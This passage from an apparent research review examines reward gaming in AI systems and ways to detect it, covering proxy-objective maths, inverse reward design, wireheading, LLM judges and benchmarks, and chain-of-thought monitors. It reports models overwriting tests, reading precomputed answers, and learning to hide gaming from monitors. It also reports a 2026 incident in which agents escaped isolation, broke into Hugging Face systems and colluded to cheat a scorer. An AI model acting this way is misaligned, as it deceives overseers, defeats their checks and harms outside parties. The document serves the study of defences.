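If the tests measure only correctness, at a weight of 1, and the alignment gap is 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 for correctness and 0.5 for readability. The agent shifts effort towards correctness until a little more effort on either quality would count equally. Correctness then gets four times as much effort as readability, or 0.8 against 0.2, and the value falls to $\sqrt{0.8}+\sqrt{0.2}$, or 1.342.

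The next table shows what happens if the designers add a check on readability.

| Weight of the readability check | Agent's weights | Effort on correctness and readability | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1 and 0.5 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 1.342 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.414 |
| 2 | 1 and 1.5 | 0.31 and 0.69 | 1.387 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 1.342 |

A check therefore has to measure the missing dimension and give it the right weight. At a weight of 3 the check does no good, and at any higher weight the designers would be better off without it. The right weight also depends on the other weights, so giving both dimensions a weight of 2 would work. The penalty $\lambda$ in the combined objective is also a weight that someone has to choose.

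Wang and Huang prove that if the evaluation leaves out any dimension, the agent puts less effort into it than the designers would like, or at most the same amount. That makes some distortion inevitable under their assumptions, but it needn't be large. In the example, the loss is about 5 percent of the best value, though it would be about 23 percent if the alignment gap were 0.9. The loss also shrinks if effort on a measured dimension improves an unmeasured one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

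Wang and Huang propose a distortion index, the ratio of the agent's weight to the designers' weight, which developers could calculate before releasing a system. They claim that any dimension weighted too heavily in the evaluation will receive too much effort, but that isn't always true. Suppose three dimensions are equally valuable, and the evaluation gives the first a weight of 2, the second a weight of 10 and the third no weight. With the same returns and alignment gap as before, the first gets only about 7 percent of the effort, though its weight is twice what it should be. Calculating the index also requires a fairly detailed account of value, because it uses the designers' own weights, which Wang and Huang suggest getting from experts or studies of users.

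The fifth axiom is about agents that use tools. If every pair of tools adds one dimension, an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 dimensions and one with 100 tools has at least 5,050. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would cover about 91 percent of the dimensions for the agent with 10 tools and 10 percent for the agent with 100. Wang and Huang conclude that gaming becomes more severe without limit as agents get more tools.

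Their model does not support this conclusion. With 100 equally valuable dimensions and everything else as before, measuring 50 of them leaves the designers about 5 percent short of the best value. Measuring only one leaves them about 0.5 percent short, because an evaluation that covers so little of the work draws little effort away from the rest. Such a narrow evaluation might also lead an agent to absorb less of the designers' objective, which would increase the loss, but the model holds the alignment gap fixed.

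One objection is that a single judge could read the whole trajectory and score everything at once. Wang and Huang reply that one score gives the agent feedback on only one dimension, however sophisticated the judge is. This reply is weak, because the agent in their own model always maximises a single number. The perfect evaluation in the table adds two measurements into one score without losing anything. A judge whose score gave every dimension its proper weight would cause no distortion either. The difficulty is finding such a judge, because its score would have to reflect what the designers value and how much they value each thing.

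### Treating the written reward as evidence

If designers can't write an adequate objective, they could build a system that doesn't take the written one literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind and check that it works in them. The reward is therefore strong evidence of what they want in those situations, but much weaker evidence of what they want elsewhere.

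They assume that designers are more likely to write a reward if it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. Let $\tilde w$ be the written reward and $w$ a candidate for the true one. Both are lists of weights on features of a trajectory, such as how much of it crosses grass. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, so that $w^\top\tilde\phi$ is how good that behaviour is if $w$ is the true reward. The probability of the candidate, given the written reward, is then

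$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

$P(w)$ is the candidate's probability before anyone looks at the written reward. The number $\beta$ is larger when the designers are better at writing rewards. $\tilde Z(w)$ adjusts for how well the other rewards the designers could have written would have performed.

Suppose the coding agent's designers wrote a reward for passing the tests at a time when the agent could not edit the test files. The agent considers three candidates for what they truly want:

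- the tests pass, however that comes about
- the program passes the original tests
- the tests fail.

Suppose the designers had to choose between rewarding passing and rewarding failing, and let $\beta$ be 3. The chance that they would reward passing is 95 percent if either of the first two candidates is true and 5 percent if the third is. An agent that began with equal probabilities and sees a reward for passing now gives the first two 49 percent each and the third 2 percent. It has almost ruled out the third candidate but can't tell which of the first two is right, because they agree whenever the agent can't edit the tests.

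The agent then gets permission to edit the test files, and faces a problem it can solve honestly only 10 percent of the time. If we ignore the unlikely third candidate, overwriting the tests earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5, while an honest attempt earns an average of 0.1 under either remaining candidate. An agent that maximised the average would overwrite the tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average is the same as planning with a single averaged reward, so the uncertainty has no effect. They have the agent plan for the worst plausible candidate instead, which makes the honest attempt the better choice.

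"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a simulated world where a robot drives to a target over dirt and grass. The designer never considers lava, and the training maps contain none, but it covers 5 percent of the test maps. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava. The robot that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it, because rewards that penalise lava would have produced the same behaviour in training as the designer's reward.

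In another version, the robot had two sensors that agreed about the terrain in training. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors registered as the target. The disagreement between the sensors resembles the boat race, where points and progress normally go together but do not in the lagoon.

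The method worked less well when the robot first sorted each patch of ground into a known type and then applied the reward to the result. The robot often labeled unfamiliar ground as something familiar, which removed some of the information that would have made it cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also admit that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such cases.

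Inverse reward design needs a lot of information, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists. The system needs the set of rewards the designer could have written and the behavior each one would have produced. It also needs a prior, which is a set of candidates for the true reward with a starting probability for each. In the example, the agent avoided overwriting the tests only because somebody had included the second candidate in the prior.

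### Learning value from a reward that can be faked

Wireheading is a harder case because the system can change the evidence it is supposed to learn from. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, recommends defining an agent's goals in terms of its model of the world rather than a signal it receives. He compares this with his own reasons for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. He can predict that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and family, and he cares about them now. An agent designed this way needs an accurate model of the world, though Hibbard notes that an agent without one would fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading.

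The drawback is that somebody has to write down a utility function, which gives the value of each state of the world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose an agent that learns the utility function from rewards instead. They prove that this doesn't help on its own, because such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner does and so has the same reason to wirehead.

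One of their examples is an agent that can either leave a chess game in a neutral position, which is worth 0, or lose it. By its initial estimate, losing has a two-thirds chance of being worth −1 and a one-third chance of being worth +1. The agent can lose deliberately and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. It will then conclude that losing was worth +1 all along, so before it acts, it rates this plan above the neutral position.

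Everitt and Hutter prevent this with a constraint on the agent's actions. The agent can predict its reward either from its model of the world, which includes the state of its sensors, or from its beliefs about the utility function. In the chess example, the first method predicts a reward of 1 with certainty after the agent rigs the sensor, while the second gives that reward only a one-third chance. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state that the action might lead to, which rules out rigging the sensor. Losing is then worth $\frac{2}{3}(-1)+\frac{1}{3}(1)$, or −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

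Everitt and Hutter prove that, under this constraint, the value of an action depends only on the states it leads to and on what the agent already believes about their utility. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it gains nothing by choosing which evidence to see, so nobody has to list the actions that count as wireheading.

They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, 15 of which distorted the reward. An ordinary agent always chose a state that falsely reported the maximum reward. The constrained agent usually had only the undistorted states to choose from. The setup required a list of ten possible utility functions and two states in which the researchers knew the reward was genuine.

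That is a small amount of trusted information, but the simulation was also very small. The theory covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to choose a good list of utility functions for a realistic task. They also assume that the reward is the true utility until something interferes with it. The circling boat violates this assumption. The game's score counter worked as designed, and the agent would have correctly learned that hitting targets was worth points.

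### Checking experience before learning from it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, put a related idea into practice. Their agent checks whether learning from a new experience would make its behaviour worse by its current standards. The unit of experience is a transition, which records one action, the situation before and after it, and the reward. When the reward for a transition differs enough from what the agent expected, it does the following:

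1. It makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new transition in its memory and one without.
2. It simulates how each copy would behave and scores the results with its current estimates of reward and long-term value.
3. It keeps the transition if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the transition and starts the task again.

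In one task, the agent is supposed to push a box up, but a faulty tile gives 5 points whenever the agent steps on it. The agent gets the most reward by using the tile repeatedly, which pushes the box down. An agent that has already learned to value pushing the box up can predict that learning from the tile would lead to behaviour it currently rates as worse, so it discards the transition.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. Ordinary agents learned to exploit the faulty rewards. Agents with the check did about as well on the intended objective as agents trained on the true reward. The check made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower on the robot tasks.

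They also prove that if the agent's estimate of how good a policy is is always within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the check won't accept a transition that would lower true performance by more than $2\epsilon$, or reject one that would raise it by more than $2\epsilon$. This guarantee is useful only if $\epsilon$ is small, and measuring $\epsilon$ requires the true reward.

The agent's standards come from early experience without any gaming. An agent without this experience did no better than an ordinary one. In the box task, 300 steps of this experience were enough in every run. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected it in versions of the tasks with the loophole removed, which they could do only because they knew what the loophole was. For the robots, random movements were enough, since these were unlikely to trigger the faulty rewards.

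In one task, the agent had to water tomatoes, but it could make every tomato look watered by stepping into a bucket. Here the check worked only when the researchers also gave it a model of the world that recorded which tomatoes were really wet.

The clean experience may account for much of the success. Without the check, an agent trained on a fixed reward model learned from clean experience matched the agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The check mattered where the reward model had errors. In one grid world, where crossing a certain square was wrong whether or not a supervisor was present, removing the check led to gaming and a sharp fall in true performance.

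Another of their results is relevant to the combined objective $R-\lambda D$. Discarding suspicious transitions worked better than keeping them with a large negative reward. The penalties also taught the copies to avoid the exploit, so the simulations no longer showed where learning from it would lead. A penalty can therefore weaken a detector even when the agent isn't hiding its behaviour.

Opryshko and colleagues present the method as an alternative to Laidlaw and colleagues' recommendation to stay close to a safe policy. They looked for a penalty strength that would favour the best policy over both the safe starting policy and a gaming one. In one grid world they found none in any run. In another they found one in 40 to 100 percent of runs, depending on how they set up the comparison. Staying close to a safe policy is thus hardest to use as a safeguard when the best behaviour is very different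 from the safe policy, though their own method also needs a trusted starting point, clean experience.

The check's proponents acknowledge that it would not stop the CoastRunners boat. The method protects what the agent has learned to value, including any mistakes. If the agent learns early that hitting targets is good, circling in the lagoon scores well by its current standards. The rewards there also match what it expects, so many of the transitions would not trigger the check.

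### When the right answer is not among the candidates

Uncertainty about the objective makes a system safer only if something close to the true objective is among the possibilities it considers, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say of their own method. In the coding example, suppose the designers really want a program that works for its users, but the agent considers only two possible objectives, passing the tests and passing the original tests. A program that exploits a gap in the original tests fully satisfies both, so even an agent that plans for the worst case will write it. More evidence can't correct this, because it only shifts the agent's confidence between two wrong objectives.

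Developers of language models often represent uncertainty with less computation by training several reward models and averaging their scores or taking the lowest. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging helps if it brings the reward closer to the true one, measured on the language model's outputs before training. Improvements in the averaged reward then carry over to the true reward. Averaging works well if the reward models' errors differ enough to cancel out.

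Reward models in a group often share weaknesses. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which groups did better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from general text). But even these groups didn't eliminate gaming, because all the members had some weaknesses in common. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who found that how much a group's members disagreed was only weakly related to how wrong the group was. This is a problem for methods that rely on estimated uncertainty, such as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which reduces how much a system learns where the reward is probably wrong.

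*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows the same weakness in training. The researchers trained a language model on school mathematics problems, using the judgements of several other models as the reward. Its accuracy improved at first, but with further training accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, much as had happened with a single evaluator. The model had apparently found kinds of answer that misled all the evaluators, so their agreement was no longer evidence that an answer was right.

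### Why a separate check may need less knowledge

Even if every training signal is an imperfect objective, a detector can be useful without containing a complete one. It can veto a trajectory without ranking the others, just as a food inspector can close a kitchen without knowing which of its dishes tastes best. There are about a million ways to divide twenty kinds of trajectory into acceptable and unacceptable, but more than two billion billion ways to rank them. Designers who can agree that overwriting tests is wrong may never agree on how to weigh readability against speed.

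A veto can't replace an objective, though, because an agent that does nothing will never break a rule against overwriting tests. Something else must give the agent a reason to write good programs. Combining a proxy with a detector works when the proxy ranks acceptable trajectories well and the detector only has to remove the bad ones.

A detector can also use hindsight. A reward has to arrive soon enough for the system to learn from it, which usually means at the end of the task. If a program fails for its users a month later, reviewers can go back to the agent's trajectory and discover that it wrote the program to handle only the cases in the tests. They can do this without having described this kind of gaming in advance.

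Using a check as the reward also takes more time than using it to detect gaming. Suppose a training run produces a million trajectories and an engineer needs half an hour to review one properly. Reviewing them all would take 500,000 hours, so the engineer's judgement can't be the reward. Reviewing a random sample of 300 would take 150 hours. If 1 percent of the trajectories involve gaming, the sample has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. That would be enough to warn the developers, but not to identify which of the unreviewed trajectories to remove.

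These advantages depend on what developers do with the verdicts. If developers subtract a penalty for each flag, the vetoes become part of a reward that ranks everything the agent might do, and the dilemma applies fully. Discarding flagged trajectories is milder, but gamed trajectories that the detector misses are still rewarded.

Selection can have a similar effect even if no verdict enters the training reward. Suppose developers train 20 versions of a system, all of which game the reward, and release one that passes the detector. If the detector has an independent 10 percent chance of missing the gaming in each version, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will pass. Developers avoid this if they respond to a flag by stopping to investigate instead of trying the next version. But they must also work out what went wrong and change the objective, which takes more knowledge than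 vetoing a version.

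## Do language models already supply the account of value?

Language models may already contain an account of value that developers can use to detect reward gaming. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people explain what they meant, complain that somebody missed the point, and accuse one another of cheating. A model that predicts such writing well has probably learned much of what people want. If so, developers could use it to distinguish gaming from honest work without relying on the reward, and with little extra work.

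Armstrong and Mindermann's result about behaviour doesn't refute this, because a language model only has to reproduce the verdicts people reach when they judge one another's wishes. It doesn't have to prove the normative assumptions people rely on to reach them.

Some of the best evidence comes from models that cheated. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, but its program found and returned the answer that the scoring system had already calculated. When METR then asked o3 whether its plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. The boat agent in CoastRunners could not have answered such a question, because it had no general knowledge of what races are for.

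On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably answered that its gaming did match the user's intentions, so the model often has knowledge of what the user intends, but not always.

### Predicting values and having them

The same idea had already caused an argument about MIRI's earlier work. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) claims that MIRI researchers used to expect two separate difficulties: specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and making an AI care about that function. Barnett thinks GPT-4 came close to removing the first.

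Barnett takes one example from an old essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, about wishing for your mother to get out of a burning building. If you only ask for her to be far from the building's centre, the wish could come true in a way that kills her. You also want her alive and unhurt, and you want many other things you didn't think to mention. GPT-4 usually understands such a request as a person would. Barnett stresses that people can also ask it which outcomes are good and get a usable answer, whereas an AI that merely understood human values might lie or stay silent. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

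Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to find it hard to predict what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because designers have to get those values into the system's preferences, which is a different and much harder task than getting them into its predictions.

METR's experiments with o3 fit this distinction. On one task, METR added various instructions to the prompt and ran the model 20 times with each. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), o3 gamed the task in 16 of the 20 runs with the original prompt and in 19 when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. The increase means little with so few runs, but the instruction clearly didn't solve the problem. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still gamed it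 in 14 runs.

Yudkowsky's reply is less damaging to the case for judges than to hopes for a well-behaved agent. A judge has to recognise and report gaming, which it can do even if the agent doesn't care about the user's intentions. Much of the disagreement between Barnett and MIRI is therefore about how to make an agent care about those intentions, which a detector doesn't have to do.

According to another reply in the same discussion, a very short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what is good, but nobody thinks this would make advanced AI safe, so it is unclear why asking GPT-4 should help. One commenter answered that a person on the phone would lack context and be far too slow to consult about every decision, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decisions.

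The commenter is right about speed in detection, and price matters just as much. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) spent less than $5 to run one judge on about 5,000 records, or roughly $1,000 per million. Long records cost more, but people could never review that many records for anything close to that price.

### How often judges are right

RH-Detect combines eleven public datasets, with 92,761 rows, into a benchmark for detectors. Quan and colleagues tested six judges on 5,021 records from six of the datasets. Each judge read a task and a model's response, then estimated the probability that the user would want to know about the response as possible reward hacking. The judges had no special training and saw the designers' intentions only if the record included them.

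The table includes AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct flags against false alarms as the flagging threshold changes. Like the percentages for Pan and colleagues' detectors, AUC is the chance of ranking a gamed case above an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. The last two columns separate two datasets of agents using tools, METR's MALT and Deshpande and colleagues' TRACE, from the other four. This TRACE is a set of coding trajectories, unrelated to the method of the same name that measures reasoning effort.

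| Judge | AUC | False alarms | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.960 | 9.4% | Not tested on MALT | Not reported |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

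These are good results for cheap models without any special training, and stronger models might do better. But the four best judges with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the tool-using agents, the cases most like the coding agent. The share of gamed records they caught was also 25 to 28 percentage points lower. Quan and colleagues point out that the datasets also differ in other ways, including length and subject, so the use of tools may not be the cause.

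The labels also differ in how they were verified. People verified them only for MALT and TRACE, which supply about a fifth of the records. A language model verified the labels for another 43 percent, and nobody verified them for about a third. Many of those labels are probably right anyway, because the researchers had prompted a model to produce the gaming. Even so, the judges did worst on the records whose labels people had verified.

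Accuracy also varied with the type of gaming. The same four judges were right at least 98 percent of the time about tampering with the reward, though every example came from one dataset in which a model removed a check from a test file. They were right roughly 90 to 95 percent of the time about deception and superficial style, and 79 to 92 percent about responses that passed an evaluation without solving the task. They were right only 54 to 72 percent of the time about interference with the environment, such as changing a time limit, but there were at most 43 examples.

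About half of the benchmark's records are gamed, a far higher share than developers would usually see. METR found that o3 gamed 0.7 percent of its runs on one large collection of tasks. If Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were as accurate on those runs as on the benchmark, it would flag about 6 of the 7 gamed runs in every 1,000, along with 22 honest ones. METR had a similar problem with its own monitor and used it only to choose runs for people to review.

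Training on labelled examples doesn't reliably make a judge better at detecting gaming. Quan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each of the six. Training raised the model's AUC on five datasets but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.73 on the other. In another experiment, training on free-form responses gave an almost perfect AUC of 0.997 on similar responses, but only 0.445 on multiple-choice questions about related behaviour. The model apparently learned features of the data more than a general idea of cheating.

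### Judging actions without the reasoning

A judge may also depend on the agent to reveal what it is doing. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) instructed three strong models to look for ways to pass automated tests without doing the tasks properly. It collected 3,632 gamed trajectories across 331 tasks and compared them with 2,352 honest ones. GPT-5.4 judged each gamed trajectory in three versions: the original, one with explicit mentions of cheating removed from the reasoning, and one with only the actions and their results.

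| What the judge saw | AUC | Gaming caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning and actions | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning without mentions of cheating | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions and results only | 0.92 | 44% |

The last column shows how many gamed trajectories the judge flagged when the researchers set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest ones. That number fell by almost half, while the AUC hardly changed. The AUC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag too many honest trajectories to be useful, so a developer who can tolerate only a few false alarms should pay more attention to the last column.

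The comparison is weak because Bercovich and colleagues altered only the gamed trajectories. The honest ones kept their full commentary, and their average suspicion score is the same in all three comparisons. If removing the commentary also made honest work look less suspicious, a fair comparison would show a smaller drop. The researchers also had 1,216 trajectories in which an agent was told to cheat but solved the task properly. Comparing the gamed trajectories with these would have been a harder test of whether the judge recognised cheating or just an agent looking for a way to cheat.

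Still, the results suggest that some of a judge's success comes from reading the model's own admissions. METR's examples were often easy to recognise because o3 openly described its tricks in code comments. Without such comments, reviewers sometimes needed to know the task well and read the code carefully.

### Asking the system to report on itself

OpenAI has also experimented with confessions, in which a model answers and then reports whether it followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that games a test keeps that reward even if it admits doing so.

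This could give a judge facts it would otherwise lack, such as where the agent found an answer. It is less helpful when the model misunderstands what the user wanted. On the tasks where o3 thought its gaming matched the user's intentions, it might have confessed sincerely and reported nothing wrong. A person or another model also has to decide during training which confessions are honest, so the method still relies on a judgement from outside the confession.

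### A judgement that did not reach the scorer

A good account of value can achieve little if nobody connects it to training or evaluation, as an incident in July 2026 shows. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models got out and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

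For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the evaluation, ExploitGym, within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheating.

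SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that many of the agents' messages concerned challenges the investigators describe as "impossible". The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

Condemning the agents' attack on another company does not require a theory of human values. The evaluation asked agents to hack, but anyone who read the instructions would know that it did not ask them to attack another company. A capable language model would very probably have reached the same verdict from the instructions and a record of the agents' actions. But the automated scorer checked only the solutions that agents submitted, so a verdict on their conduct would not have affected the score.

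The incident therefore shows that developers also have to collect the right records, have them read in time, and act on the result, not that language models lack an account of value. That can cost much more than a benchmark suggests. According to SC Magazine UK, the investigators used about $400,000 worth of API credits from OpenAI, presumably to have language models analyse the records. They were investigating about 1,200 agents over several days, which is a very different job from classifying 5,000 separate responses.

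### Whether a judge is independent

A judge's verdict on a coding agent is independent of the tests, because the judge doesn't derive it from their results. But the judge and the agent may have learned from much of the same text, and may even be the same model. Such a judge can still be useful. For example, o3 recognised its own cheating, and in *Terminal Wrench* GPT-5.4 detected its own gaming better than that of the other two models. Given only actions and results, GPT-5.4 had an AUC of 0.95 for its own trajectories, 0.93 for Claude Opus 4.6's and 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. These scores don't suggest that it is lenient towards itself, but with only one judge we can't tell whether GPT-5.4 is better at recognising its own habits or simply cheats more obviously.

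Shared weaknesses matter more when the reward also comes from a language model. In rubric-based training, the reward is the score a judge model gives each answer against a written list of criteria. The judge may also give higher scores for features that aren't on the list. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known bias. They trained a small model on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, good wishes or self-praise.

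The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments. It started sooner when the rewarded feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones. For example, good wishes in answers to health questions were equally common in both, and the model began exploiting them after 68 training steps. It took 460 steps to begin exploiting self-praise, which was more common in bad answers. The biases a model finds first may therefore be the hardest to distinguish from quality.

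A second judge can miss the damage. In one experiment, a model trained with the bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without it. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the model trained with the bonus scored slightly higher, 10.5 against 8.5, so a developer who relied on that evaluator alone would have seen no problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that the evaluator shared some of the preferences that the model had learned to exploit. They didn't test this explanation, and the two-point difference may be chance.

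A monitor can sometimes overcome a weakness it shares with the judge by examining the same evidence differently. Monitors that read the outputs from each training step separately missed the gaming in three of the six runs. An agent that compared early outputs with late ones found it in all six, and its estimate of when the gaming began was off by 20 steps on average. The agent and the biased judge both used Qwen models. A single answer that praises itself may look harmless, but the problem is much easier to see when nearly every answer starts to do it. All six runs contained gaming, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

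Developers can also combine a judge with a check that fails for different reasons. METR compared its language-model monitor with a search for unusually high scores on runs by an older Claude model. Both methods found the same two gamed runs, the monitor alone found two more, and the search alone found one more. The monitor therefore caught two of the three runs that the search found. If it caught gamed runs at that rate in general, the four it found would imply a total of about six, including one that neither method found.

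The numbers are very small, and the estimate assumes that the two methods' misses are unrelated, which would not be true of two judges that overlook the same kinds of cases.

### When the instructions don't settle the matter

Some cases remain difficult even for a judge with no blind spots. In one of METR's programming tasks, agents often assumed they had access to the answers and wrote code to read them, but there were no answers to find. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit from training, but acknowledged that it might not really be cheating. In another task, models often used operations the instructions prohibited. METR could not tell whether they had learned to break the rule for a higher score or had just forgotten it.

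In such cases, a judge may give a 50 percent probability that the user would want to know about a trajectory, but that number can mean different things. The judge may be missing a fact, such as whether the program works, in which case more evidence would help. Or it may have all the facts and correctly predict that half of users would object. A better judge would then give the same answer, and the developers would still have to decide what to do.

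RH-Detect can't show how judges handle many of these cases, because its only labels are gaming and honest work. The full benchmark contains 1,482 attempts that earned no reward or otherwise failed, but includes them in neither group. Barnett's standard, whether a model can judge outcomes about as well as people do, doesn't help either, because where people disagree there is no single human verdict to match.

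Other cases are ambiguous only because the judge lacks information about a particular job. For example, it may not have been told that a security team asked the coding agent to try overwriting the tests. One sentence about the purpose of the exercise would fix this. Language models can supply most of the common knowledge needed to interpret that sentence, so the team has much less to specify than if it had to rank every outcome. But the team still has to write the sentence, and if it hasn't decided whether some shortcut is acceptable, the judge can only guess what the team would decide.

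## Does a detector still work once the system is trained against it?

Most accuracy figures for judges and probes come from fixed sets of trajectories. If developers train the system with a penalty for each flag, as in the objective $R-\lambda D$, its behavior changes in response to the detector. The system may stop gaming the reward, or it may learn evasion, continuing to game it in ways the detector misses. Researchers have seen both, sometimes in different runs against the same detector.

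### Penalising a model's reasoning

In work reported in 2025, OpenAI researchers used one language model to monitor another's chain of thought during training, and they penalised reasoning that showed a plan to game the reward. The reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor, according to Cundy and Gleave (2025) in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) concludes that a model trained this way can keep the bad behaviour while making it harder to see. Fewer flags could therefore mean less gaming or just less visible gaming, and developers would need some other check to find out which.

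A smaller experiment had a similar result. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems and rewarded it for the task and for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning. The model learned to satisfy the monitor while still gaming its answers.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training can indirectly affect a model's reasoning even when developers try to protect it by leaving it out of the reward, for instance if the people who rate the model's answers also see its reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites later work in which training on outputs alone made the reasoning less revealing, even on tasks not used in training.

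Some researchers are trying to reverse this. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. The method needs no labels, but it preserved the monitor's usefulness about as well as one that used the true labels. But the paper also shows that a monitor can't always interpret informative reasoning correctly.

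### Probes and judges as penalties

The most thorough test of detectors in training is by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three settings where it learned to game the reward without any prompting to do so:

- In the coding setting, the model earns 3 points if its program passes the tests and 0.5 if the program compiles. It can game the reward by overwriting the function that runs the tests.
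- In the medical setting, it earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer. If it is wrong but agrees with what the patient suggested, it still earns half a point.
- In the biography setting, it earns points for accuracy, quality and detail, but detail counts double. It can game the reward by inventing facts.

They ran each experiment ten times, shuffling the training data each time. In the coding setting, they counted a run as gaming if gamed answers came to outnumber correct ones or if the model's answers became useless. They also measured how many problems the trained model could solve once they had closed the loophole, to check that the penalty hadn't stopped the gaming by stopping the model from learning.

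One detector was a probe trained on examples of deception unrelated to the coding task. The other was a judge, a much larger Qwen model given a general description of reward gaming that did not mention the loophole. The model lost 3 points for each flag, the same number it earned for passing the tests.

In most of the coding runs, the model gamed the reward anyway. Models trained against the judge ended up only slightly better at programming than before training, and models trained against the probe ended up slightly worse. Both did far worse than models trained without the loophole.

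### Errors without a pattern

To test how much detector accuracy mattered, Wong and colleagues built artificial detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The versions with 70 and 90 percent accuracy matched or outperformed real detectors that were equally or more accurate before training, both at suppressing gaming and at improving the model's programming.

Their explanation is that random errors leave no pattern to learn. If a detector misses one gamed answer in ten at random, the model can't make a miss more likely, whereas training reinforces any trick that a real detector consistently misses.

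Wong and colleagues also work out what the model should prefer when the detector is 90 percent accurate. A gamed answer compiles and passes, which earns 3.5 points, but nine times out of ten it loses 3. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and solves the problem about 35 percent of the time, but it loses 3 points to a false alarm one time in ten. The averages are

$$3.5-0.9\times 3=0.8$$

for gaming and

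$$0.5+0.35\times 3-0.1\times 3=1.25$$

for trying. Honest work pays better, so the model has a reason to keep doing it.

The same calculation applies to the other detectors. The rows for the judge and the probe use their error rates from before training, as if their errors were random too.

| Detector | Gaming caught | False alarms | Average reward for gaming | Average reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
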